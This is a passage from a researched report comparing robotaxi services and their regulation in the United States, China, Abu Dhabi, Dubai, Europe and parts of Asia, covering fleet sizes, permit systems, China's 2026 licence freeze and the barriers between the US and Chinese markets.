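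Ranking the companies by number of cities nearly reverses the order. WeRide does business in more than 60 cities in 13 countries, according to Xinkuaibao's *WeRide's Q3 Revenue Hits a Record 320 Million Yuan* (2026), but that figure covers all its autonomous vehicles, not only robotaxis. ifeng's *WeRide's Revenue Rose 88%, So Why Did Its Adjusted Loss Widen?* (2026) lists WeRide robotaxi services in only four places outside mainland China: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore and the canton of Zurich. Apollo Go claims 30 cities, including London, where it is still testing, and Shenzhen, where anyone in its service area can pay for a driverless ride.

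Waymo has the fewest of the three, at about 15 areas. Herger writes of 13 areas but lists 14, then reaches 15 by counting San José separately from San Francisco.

Waymo ranks low here because it puts hundreds of cars into each of its main cities before expanding to others. That shortens waiting times and makes the service reliable. A company can add a city to its list with a permit and a few test cars. This may help it attract partners and investors, but the cars carry few passengers. Baidu now seems to be moving towards Waymo's approach. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in November that Apollo Go would concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and get more use out of the cars it has.

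## Why are most robotaxis in the United States and China?

The United States and China both had companies that could afford to lose money for a decade, and local governments that let them test on public streets and later charge for rides. Most other countries lacked at least one of these. Money and years of testing largely explain why the leading developers are American and Chinese, but which cities have robotaxis depends more on whether local governments allow them.

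### Weighing the causes

A robotaxi company has to spend heavily for years before it earns much from fares. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise before giving up in 2024, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 alone. Pony.ai and WeRide sold shares to the public, and neither had made a profit by April 2026, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Few companies outside the United States and China could find investors this patient. But money doesn't guarantee a service. Ford and Volkswagen put billions into the developer Argo AI and then closed it in 2022.

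A strong car industry explains only part of the pattern. Germany, Japan and South Korea build millions of cars a year, but in May 2026 the IEA listed only tests in Europe, Japan and Korea. Waymo built most of its fleet from the Jaguar I-Pace, which a contractor assembled in Austria. In China the industry does help, mainly with price and speed. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) attributes the low costs and fast production of Chinese robotaxi companies to the country's mature supply chain for electric cars. Pony.ai told Wang (2026), in *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet*, that the materials for its latest self-driving kit cost nearly 70% less than before. Such savings help a company grow from hundreds of cars to thousands, but it first needs permission to operate.

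Both countries also have large ride-hailing markets, so robotaxi companies can attract people who already order cars by phone. In San Francisco, Waymo overtook Lyft in 2025 to become the second most-used ride-hailing service, according to the IEA. But India and Brazil also have large ride-hailing markets, and they have almost no robotaxi industry. Low wages there weaken the case for replacing drivers, though Baidu operates robotaxis in China, where drivers' wages are also low by American standards.

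Years of local testing are harder to replace. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* reports that Chinese authorities have also opened more than 57,000 km of roads to testing, on which companies have driven over 220 million km. The article gives these figures for 2026, but they are probably running totals, since Wang had already counted more than 35,000 km of test roads in February. The distance driven also seems to leave out much of the driving in paid services, since Huxiu reports that Apollo Go alone had driven more than 390 million km autonomously by the end of October.

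No company can collect that experience on public roads without permission. The effect of permission is clearest where the other causes are equal. Waymo can use the same money, software and cars in New York as in California, and New York is one of the best taxi markets in the world, but Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in California and no public service in New York. Abu Dhabi had no robotaxi developer comparable to Waymo or Baidu, but it was willing to grant permits, so WeRide brought the technology from China.

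### How each country reached commercial service

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, with engineers from the driverless-car races that the American military's research agency had held a few years earlier. Waymo began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, with safety operators in the cars. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November, according to a Reuters list of launches in Claims Journal. S&P Global Mobility put the fleet at about 1,500 cars in May 2025, 16 years after the project began. Waymo added the next 1,000 in only six months.

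Most of Waymo's early rivals gave up. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Argo AI closed in 2022. Cruise, Waymo's closest competitor in San Francisco, lost its California permits after a crash in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Zoox survived as part of Amazon, which bought it in 2020. Backing from large technology companies probably helped both Waymo and Zoox survive.

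China's robotaxi industry started later than that of the United States, and partly in California. Baidu began work on self-driving cars in 2013. Pony.ai and WeRide started in Silicon Valley, in 2016 and 2017, then built their businesses mainly in China. In August 2022, nearly two years after Waymo's public launch in Phoenix, Baidu obtained China's first permits for paid driverless rides, which covered parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

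Shanghai took longer. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) begins on 1 March 2018, when the city issued China's first test plates, valid on 5.6 km of road. Shanghai licensed its first demonstration taxis in 2023 and let four companies carry passengers in driverless cars from July 2024. Pony.ai launched paid rides there in August 2025, more than seven years after the first plates.

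China has had failures too. AutoX announced in 2022 that it had 1,000 robotaxis. It later left the Chinese market and became Tensor, an American company that wants to sell self-driving cars to private buyers.

### Who permits what in the United States

The US federal government regulates how cars are built, and the states decide who may operate them on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own cars and don't need the agency's approval before selling them, though it can later investigate or order a recall. No federal standard yet covers how well the software drives. Federal rules therefore don't stop a company from adding sensors and a computer to an ordinary car, as Waymo did with the Jaguar, and running it without a driver.

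The manufacturer of a car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption, because several standards assume a human driver. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox has a factory that can build more than 10,000 a year, so the cap would limit it to less than a quarter of its capacity.

Zoox received its exemption for commercial service in the summer of 2026. In September, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin without going through the exemption process. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". The case shows a weakness of self-certification, which lets a company put a car on the road before any dispute over whether it meets the standards is settled.

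The Trump administration wants to loosen equipment rules for automated cars while writing the first rules on how they drive. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that officials were working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road. Both efforts fit the national strategy that the US Department of Transportation announced on 3 September in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The department promises fewer regulatory barriers and "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", and aims for more consistent rules and easier travel between states.

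Congress has been trying to pass a general law on self-driving cars since 2017, when the House approved the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate failed to pass its own version. A new SELF DRIVE Act, from early 2026, would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and limit the states' power to set performance rules. It does not appear to have become law. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill that would set national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026).

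#### California, Texas and Arizona

California has the most demanding state system, because a company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the car may drive. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and regular use, and the regular-use permit specifies the operating area. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. San Francisco's fire and transport officials opposed round-the-clock driverless service in 2023, but the city had no power to refuse it, and the commission approved it by three votes to one.

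The permits also let California impose conditions later, as it did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo from its freeways. The state collects detailed trip data too, so outsiders know how many rides Waymo gives in California but have to guess the number for other places.

Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars on its roads without a special permit, provided that they had insurance, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic law. The law also stopped cities from adding their own rules. The state tightened its rules in 2025, and since May 2026 a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. It gets this largely on its own written assurances, together with a plan for police and firefighters. Tesla's Cybercabs were still operating in Austin in September, so Tesla presumably has this authorisation, but that is weak evidence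 of how well the cars drive.

In Arizona, a company certifies that its driverless cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, then gets an ordinary ride-hailing permit. The state welcomed developers early, which helped make Phoenix the first city with a public driverless service.

Tesla's early services differed because of state rules. Texas let it operate in Austin with the driver's seat empty. In the San Francisco Bay Area it lacked the permits for driverless rides, so it ran what S&P Global Mobility describes as a charter service with human drivers. In November 2025 it received an Arizona ride-hailing permit, initially for cars with a safety driver.

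More than half of Waymo's fleet is in California, even though other places have lighter rules. San Francisco and Los Angeles have wealthy customers and many ride-hailing trips, and Waymo's engineers are close by. A company with enough money can evidently operate under strict rules, as long as meeting them leads to a permit.

#### New York and Boston

New York has no such route. State law requires a human driver except in supervised tests, and in August 2025 the city allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars with an employee at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed letting companies run a limited number of driverless taxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers' groups opposed the plan, and she withdrew it in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. The state does not appear to have opened a route to paid driverless service since.

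Boston is in a similar position. Massachusetts has allowed tests only with a human on board, and in 2025 city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a safety operator in every self-driving car and a study of the effects on jobs. Requiring an operator would remove the main saving of a robotaxi, so it would work much like a ban. Waymo has driven in the city with humans at the wheel, but as of late 2026 neither the state nor the city appears to have allowed driverless taxis.

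### From road test to paid ride in China

Chinese companies need permission from each city. Cities base their rules on a trial specification that the national ministries for industry, police and transport issued in 2021. Xiamen's draft *Rules for Road Testing, Demonstration Application and Demonstration Operation* (2026) sets out the usual steps. In a road test, the company tries out the driving system on streets the city has chosen. A "demonstration application" adds passengers or goods on a trial basis, and a "demonstration operation" is a trial of the commercial service. Xiamen's industry bureau coordinates the process, its transport bureau oversees commercial operation, and its traffic police issue temporary number plates and handle accidents.

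Going driverless is a further step, and it can be gradual. On 26 October 2026 the carmaker XPeng announced that it had won permission for demonstration operations in Guangzhou. Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*, says the approval covers the whole city, and China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) adds that the cars may carry paying passengers. A safety operator must still sit in the driver's seat.

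To remove the operator, a company in Guangzhou starts in the outer ring of the city, then moves to the middle ring and finally the centre, according to Caixin's *How Can Autonomous Driving Leave the Testing Ground?* (2026). This order makes sense for safety because streets on the outskirts are usually emptier, but it means a company has to prove itself where there are fewer customers before it can drive without staff in the centre. XPeng expects to begin trials with an empty driver's seat at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

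City governments also control how much a service can earn. Huxiu points out that they decide which roads are open to robotaxis, whether the company may charge and how many cars it may add. A company with a licence, customers and finished cars can therefore still be waiting for permission to use the cars.

Many Chinese cities have been keen to grant permission because they want the industry and its investment. About 20 are taking part in a national programme that connects cars to roadside equipment and cloud computing. Shanghai's targets for 2027 are more than six million passenger trips and about 2,000 square kilometres of open testing areas.

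The national ministries, not the cities, decide which vehicle models may go into production and set the technical standards they must meet. A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on closed grounds and on roads. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that cars must also have an override that deactivates the system.

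China has no national law on driverless cars yet. On 25 August 2026, the government submitted a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law for its first reading, with a chapter on them. The Beijing News' *Autonomous Vehicle Road Safety Rules to Be Written into Law* (2026) explains that a car would have to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules before it could be registered. If the car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless they could prove that the driving system was not involved. The law professor Zheng Zhifeng said in China Youth Daily's *First Major Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026) that this would be the first time Chinese law at this level recognised self-driving cars as legal. Until the revision passes, paid services depend mainly on local rules and trial permits.

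### The freeze of 2026

Those permits were easy to stop. After Baidu's cars stalled across Wuhan on 31 March, the three ministries met on 14 April and ordered a nationwide self-inspection, Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported. By the end of the month they had suspended new Level 4 licences, according to people Bloomberg interviewed for the story in The Star. Companies could no longer add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

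It was at least the second such freeze. Regulators had paused approvals for several months in late 2024, after protests in Wuhan by people who feared for taxi drivers' jobs.

The ministries finished their review in late June 2026, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to the developer Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. During the freeze, Shenzhen, China's most ambitious city for robotaxis, had loosened its limits on where the cars could go, even as the country was getting stricter about safety nationally. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reported that the changes, in force since 1 July, opened the way to Level 4 services across the whole city.

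Service in Wuhan recovered more slowly. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road again in early July, some with safety operators, but FintecDaily noted that the partial restart in August avoided the busy centre. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause of the failure by late July. ifeng says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were. It also reports that the final draft of the new national standard requires a car to handle the situation itself if communication or remote assistance fails. If ifeng is right about the cause, this requirement addresses the failure in Wuhan.

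The freeze is hard to see in the companies' fleet figures. Pony.ai's fleet more than doubled between February and the end of September, though some of that growth came before April or after July. Some cars may already have had permits or gone abroad. Others may have been built but still waiting for a licence, so the freeze may have delayed rides more than it slowed fleet growth.

S&P Global Mobility wrote in December 2025 that China was moving ahead faster than the United States because of supportive regulation. That claim is harder to maintain because a failure in one city stopped new permits for every company in China for about three months. In the United States, Waymo kept its California permits and went on carrying passengers when Cruise lost its own in 2023. China's system can open a city quickly when officials agree, but one company's mistake can also stop the others from getting new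 permits.

### What keeps the two markets apart

No Chinese company runs a robotaxi service in the United States, and no American company runs one in China. The main obstacle for Chinese companies is a rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It bans the import and sale of passenger cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control also may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

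The department is concerned that such systems could send data about Americans abroad or let a foreign government interfere with cars remotely. Security experts can disagree about how likely this is, but robotaxis do allow remote access, and a fault in one company's system stopped dozens of cars at once in Wuhan. The rule effectively closes the American market to Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, even if a state is willing to give them permits.

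The hardware ban doesn't cut American companies off from Chinese factories completely, because it covers parts such as modems but not lidar or the body of the car. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr supplies the basic vehicle for Waymo's newest model, and Waymo installs its own self-driving system in Arizona. But the United States has charged a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars since 2024, so importing them is expensive even though Chinese production is cheap.

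China's restrictions came before the American rule, so they are not simply retaliation. Chinese regulators treat the precise positions, images and lidar measurements that a self-driving car records as surveying data, and a foreign company must leave the surveying to a licensed Chinese partner. Since 2021, companies have also had to store important vehicle data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

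Waymo would find this especially difficult because it records a detailed map before opening a service. A Chinese partner would have to control the mapping, and Waymo could not freely send the recordings back to the United States to train its software. The American rule is stricter, since it excludes Chinese robotaxi companies almost entirely, while China allows foreign companies limited access through local partners. So far, Waymo and its Chinese rivals can compete directly only in other countries.

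## How far have Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Europe got?

Abu Dhabi is well ahead of Dubai and Europe. Paying customers have been able to ride in driverless taxis there since November 2025, and the city probably now has several hundred robotaxis. Dubai has driverless rides too, but its robotaxis made only about 50 trips a day in August 2026. In Europe, people can pay for a robotaxi ride in Zagreb and London, but only with someone in the driver's seat.

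### From trials to driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi

Robotaxis came to Abu Dhabi in 2021. They ran mostly as trials, often with a person at the wheel, according to Semafor's *Robotaxis make their Gulf debut* (2025). In November 2025 the emirate's transport regulator, the Integrated Transport Centre, announced the first commercial permits for driverless cars. One went to WeRide, which works with Uber and a local company, Tawasul. The other went to AutoGo-K2, a local operator that uses Baidu's Apollo Go technology. WeRide and Uber began commercial service on Yas Island, a leisure district, and planned to cover the rest of the city next.

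Gulf News' *Inside Abu Dhabi’s driverless future* describes how companies removed their staff in steps. The cars first carried safety operators, then drove under partial supervision, and finally drove with no employee inside. AutoGo-K2 did this quickly, with a little over 100,000 km of testing between July and September 2025. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about three hours. That distance is much too short to show how often a car has a serious crash, so the regulator presumably gave weight to Baidu's experience in China. The regulator also monitors the cars in real time and can check whether companies keep to their permits.

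WeRide's Middle East fleet grew from just over 100 robotaxis in November 2025 to more than 200 in February 2026. The company's third-quarter results put the fleet at about 400 on 31 July and about 600 by the end of October.

WeRide does not say how many of these are in Abu Dhabi. Dubai counted 144 robotaxis across all companies in August, so at least 250 of WeRide's 400 must have been somewhere else. Most of those were probably in Abu Dhabi, because WeRide's only other large Gulf market, Riyadh, was still at an early stage. A reasonable guess for Abu Dhabi now is 300 to 500 WeRide cars, plus an unknown number from AutoGo-K2. Some of these may still have safety drivers. Gulf News counted more than 120 vehicles without them some time after the November launch.

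Gulf News also reported that the service covered about half of Abu Dhabi's main urban areas. WeRide now says it covers most of the central districts of Abu Dhabi and Dubai and wants to cover them completely by the end of 2026. Its cars in Abu Dhabi made up to 20 trips in a 12-hour day in 2025, so the average must have been lower.

WeRide and Uber plan to have 1,200 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh as soon as 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *1,200 robotaxis to be deployed in UAE and KSA until 2027* (2026). At the recent pace of 200 cars in three months, they would reach that number in the summer of 2027. Uber will add cars only as regulators give approval and the service reaches certain performance targets, including driverless commercial service in the central areas of each city.

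Riyadh is the least certain of the three, and its service is probably still a trial. WeRide and Uber were already carrying passengers there in February, but WeRide claimed driverless commercial service only for Abu Dhabi. ifeng's November list of places where WeRide offers robotaxi services did not include Riyadh.

### What Dubai's four million kilometres were for

Dubai started later. In December 2025 its Roads and Transport Authority put WeRide's cars on the Uber app in Umm Suqeim and Jumeirah, near the beach, with a specialist driver on board. The authority expected driverless service in early 2026. The cars still had specialist drivers in February, but by August riders in some areas could get a driverless one. Baidu's driverless cars also became available on Uber that month. Pony.ai is the third company working with the authority.

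The government reported in August that the programme's cars had driven more than 4 million km and made 7,613 passenger trips (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 m km, 97% satisfaction*). That is about 525 km per trip. Dubai is too small for rides anywhere near that long, so the cars must have driven almost all of the distance without passengers.

By a rough estimate, Dubai's passengers travelled about 150,000 km in total, assuming an average ride of 20 km, which is long for a city taxi. Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles empty between rides. At the same rate, Dubai's passenger service would account for roughly 300,000 km, leaving about 3.7 million km, or more than 90%, for testing, mapping and training. Even if the average ride was 40 km, that share would be about 85%.

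A company has to test in a new city before it can remove the safety operator, so this isn't a sign of failure. But the 4 million km are evidence of preparation rather than of the "growing public confidence" that the government claims.

The number of trips is a better measure of use. Only 48 of the 144 cars were operating in August, and they made about 50 trips a day in total, or about one each. WeRide's robotaxis in Guangzhou average 21 trips a day each. Dubai's public transport, taxis and shared vehicles carry 1.9 million riders a day, so robotaxis accounted for about one trip in 38,000.

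Dubai aims to make a quarter of all trips autonomous by 2030. The target covers all kinds of transport, including the city's metro, which already runs without drivers, so robotaxis would only have to provide part of that share. Even so, the robotaxi service would have to grow a great deal to make a noticeable contribution.

### Why the Gulf cities chose foreign companies

Dubai and Abu Dhabi have no developers of their own, so they could get driverless taxis much sooner by inviting Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai. Local companies still get part of the business by owning or running the cars, while the foreign companies supply the software and remote support. In Dubai, for example, New Horizon Luxury Transport manages the Baidu cars that Uber's customers book.

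Both governments say they want safer roads and more efficient transport. They also want to be known as leaders in new technology, and Dubai has to transport a growing population of more than 4 million. It probably helped that taxi drivers in the Gulf are mostly migrants with little political influence. In New York, opposition from drivers' groups helped stop a similar plan.

The arrangement suits the Chinese companies too. They can't enter the American market, and the Gulf has wealthy customers and governments that can approve a service quickly. WeRide earned almost 46% of its revenue abroad in the third quarter, at higher margins than in China. Its partners pay for the cars, so it can expand without buying a fleet.

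It is unclear whether the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, interrupted any of these services. The Dubai government's August article mentions no suspension, but it is promotional and would probably leave one out. The war may have contributed to Dubai's delay in removing its drivers, though there is no direct evidence for this. Any halt to expansion was brief, since WeRide's fleet in the region doubled between February and July.

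### What is running in Europe

European services are at very different stages, and companies' announcements often make them sound further along than they are. As of early December 2026, the situation was roughly this:

| Place | Companies | Who can ride? | Is someone at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, main service | Verne, Pony.ai, Uber | paying public, since April 2026 | yes |
| Zagreb, airport route | Verne, Pony.ai | staff and invited passengers | no |
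| London | Uber, Wayve | paying public, since September 2026 | yes, a licensed driver |
| Canton of Zurich | WeRide, Swiss Federal Railways | passengers, but payment unclear | probably |
| Madrid | WeRide, Uber, AVOMO | no public service known | probably, during tests |
| Oslo | public transport authority and partners | trial | probably |
| Germany | Volkswagen and others | trials | probably |
| Luxembourg | Pony.ai and a local bus company | trial | probably |

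The "probably" entries are based partly on the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). In October, the committee wrote that nobody had yet launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe. That would rule out driverless taxis for the public in Oslo, Germany and Luxembourg, but not small tests.

#### Zagreb

Verne, a Croatian company in the group founded by the carmaker Mate Rimac, opened Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb on 8 April 2026. The service uses Pony.ai's driving system in an electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker BAIC. Uber began offering the rides in August, with a safety operator in the car (Popa, 2026, *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*).

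Verne's service in Zagreb had given more than 5,000 rides by mid-October, according to Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026). That is about 27 rides a day across the whole service, only slightly more than a single Waymo car gives in California. Verne plans a fleet of 30.

On 10 September Verne and Pony.ai started running cars without a safety operator on a 22 km route between Verne's headquarters in Zagreb's Buzin district and the airport. The cars may drive at up to 80 km/h. Staff supervise them remotely, according to Matanović (2026) in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*.

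Reports differ on who can ride in the driverless cars. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers book them through Uber. But Pony.ai and Verne announced the driverless trips as "test rides", and Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026) reported that only invited passengers were on board. Popa may have confused these trips with the supervised rides, which are available on Uber. Verne now expects to open the driverless service to the public in 2027, after an initial phase for its own employees.

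#### London

Uber and the British start-up Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in electric Ford Mustangs. BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called it the city's first self-driving taxi service. The cars don't strictly count as robotaxis, though, because each has a driver who can take the wheel or brake and who is legally responsible for the car throughout the journey.

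The service is also small. In August, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Waymo and Baidu are also preparing to launch there. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that London's rides still had licensed drivers on 1 November.

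#### Madrid and Zurich

WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO want to launch a robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026, according to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026). In September, Spain's traffic authority gave them what WeRide calls the country's first operating licence for a Level 4 passenger car. The term "operating licence" is misleading, because the licence covers tests. WeRide had only just begun to map the city when it got the licence, so a launch in December would be very fast and would almost certainly need safety operators.

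WeRide also has a robotaxi service in the canton of Zurich. It says its small bus at Zurich airport now runs without a safety operator, but it doesn't say this about its taxis in the canton, though it would have good reason to advertise it if it were true.

#### The plan for 2,000 cars

In August, Pony.ai and Uber announced that they would deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in Zagreb and four other European cities. Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026) does not name the other four cities or give a date. A fleet of 2,000 would average 400 cars per city, more than 13 times the number Verne plans for Zagreb. The plan would increase Pony.ai's current worldwide fleet by nearly three-quarters. The company can probably build the extra cars within a year or two, but getting permission to use them in five cities will be harder.

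### Why permission takes longer in Europe

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in the European Union needs an authority to approve the vehicle, and national traffic law must allow the vehicle to operate without a driver. The city may also have its own taxi rules.

Vehicle approval is stricter in the EU than in the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars. In the EU, a government authority has to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and one country's approval is valid in all the others. The EU introduced this kind of approval for fully automated cars in 2022, but limited it to 1,500 cars of each type per year. Companies can also use national permits, as Verne and Pony.ai did in Croatia, but these are valid only in the country that issues them.

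Popa contrasts the cap of 1,500 with Pony.ai's plan for 2,000 cars, but Pony.ai could stay within the cap by spreading the cars over two years or using more than one model. The cap would matter much more for a company trying to grow as fast as Waymo, which now wants to add thousands of cars a year. For European services at their present size, having to start again in every country is a bigger problem than the cap.

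The second set of rules concerns who is driving. Most European countries belong to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty under which every moving vehicle must have a driver. Since 2022 an amendment has let an automated system be the driver, but only if a country's own law provides for it. Germany passed such a law in 2021, which allows driverless cars in approved operating areas if a person elsewhere can intervene. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has let cantons approve routes for driverless vehicles since 2025. Other countries mostly offer test permits.

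City rules can still hold up a service after that. Zagreb has to amend one of its own decisions before Verne can charge for rides without an operator (Antunović, 2026, *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, 3 December). The city does not propose to limit the cars to particular streets or districts, so this looks like a delay of months at most.

#### The June proposals

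In June 2026, 17 countries including France, Germany and Italy signed a joint declaration on coordinating tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). Coordination could save companies some repeated work, but the declaration does not raise the cap on approvals or make a Croatian permit valid in Austria.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also worked on a proposal to speed things up, but its exact contents and current status are unclear. The main obstacles remained in September, when Popa still described the cap and the national permits as the rules in force. The European Parliament and the member governments would have to agree to any change in the underlying EU law, which often takes more than a year.

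#### Britain's two routes

Britain, no longer in the EU, has its own system. Its Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government intends to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. One company will then be responsible for how the car drives, and the same company or another will be responsible for dealing with problems during driverless journeys. Passengers will have no responsibility for the driving.

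The government decided in 2025 to start part of the scheme early. In April 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood put the necessary regulations before Parliament and argued in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (Lightwood, 2026) that clear rules would encourage companies to invest. Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers in driverless cars.

According to the British government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the Vehicle Certification Agency first assesses whether the car can safely drive itself, and in what conditions. A second agency, which already supervises lorries and buses, handles the permit. For a taxi-like service in England, that agency must ask the local licensing authority (TfL in London) for consent and consult any emergency services the permit is likely to affect.

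TfL then has six weeks to give or refuse consent. If it misses the deadline or refuses without written reasons, the law treats this as consent. A properly explained refusal ends the application, and the act provides no specific right of appeal. Jones Day expects the first permits to last 12 to 18 months and later ones up to five years (*Driverless vehicles on British roads*, 2026).

Uber and Wayve avoided the new process by using the older route. TfL licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, like any other Uber, so a licensed driver has to be inside. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no company had completed even the first stage of the new process in London.

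British law no longer bans driverless taxis, but Britain still has none. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. Germany has had a law for driverless cars for five years and also still has no large robotaxi service. Slow legislation explains part of Europe's delay, but companies also had less experience there and could make money sooner in places where they already had cars and customers.

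### Is Europe too slow?

AFP described the European trials in June as "seven years behind schedule". The complaint is partly justified, because Europe already depends on American and Chinese companies for much of the technology, and developers can't gain experience on roads they aren't allowed to use. Verne has given up on building its own driving system, possibly for this reason, and will concentrate on what passengers do during the ride.

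Verne has drawn €89.7 million from Croatia's share of the EU's recovery fund to develop a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, but says there are still no suitable rules for putting that car on the road. A government agency is now assessing whether the project met its goals, and Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, says the company is ready to repay the whole amount if necessary. The service now running in Zagreb is privately funded and uses ordinary cars.

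The strongest arguments for caution concern problems that supporters of robotaxis tend to treat as details. The London committee pointed out that the cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible and have no driver to help older or disabled passengers get in. It heard no convincing plan for a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted during a ride. It also worried that hesitant cars would delay buses and get in the way of emergency services. The blocked ambulance in Austin and the stalled cars in San Francisco and Wuhan show that this concern is realistic.

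The committee is also unconvinced that safety results from American cities will apply to London, where streets are narrow, crowded and irregular. That doubt is fair, but resolving it requires evidence from London, and the present trial is too small to provide much. If all 15 cars drove as far each day as Waymo's average car, they would cover about 1.2 million km in a year, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in a day and a half. The trial could help identify problems with buses, cyclists or pick-up points, but it couldn't show whether the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Its results would also be limited because a licensed driver would prevent many of the mistakes that matter most.

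A sensible compromise would be to let companies remove the driver in a limited area, then add cars only if the service works well. The committee wants something close to this, and has asked the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits itself and limit fleet sizes when the full rules arrive in 2027. At present TfL has one formal chance to influence an application, so it has a reason to refuse if it is unsure. If it could limit fleet sizes, it could find it easier to approve a small fleet. It could also use that power to hold back a safe service to protect existing taxis, so it would need to publish its criteria. By October TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide, but had not said when it would publish it.

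### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Other rich Asian countries are closer to Europe than to China in robotaxi deployment. Waymo plans to start a robotaxi service in Tokyo in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu, the city's leading taxi company, and the ride-hailing platform Go (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo to launch robotaxi service in Japan in 2027*). Nihon Kotsu already knows the city, and might oppose Waymo if it were not a partner.

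The IEA still places South Korea at the testing stage. A small night-time service has run in Seoul's Gangnam district since 2024, and it began with a safety operator in the car. Singapore has gone a little further, with a service that WeRide runs with Grab, Southeast Asia's largest ride-hailing company. It is unclear whether any of the cars there now carry the public without a safety operator.

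## How safe are robotaxis compared with human drivers?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and researchers outside the company have found a similar pattern. It is too early to be sure about deaths. No other operator publishes enough data for outsiders to check its crash rate.

### Waymo's crash record

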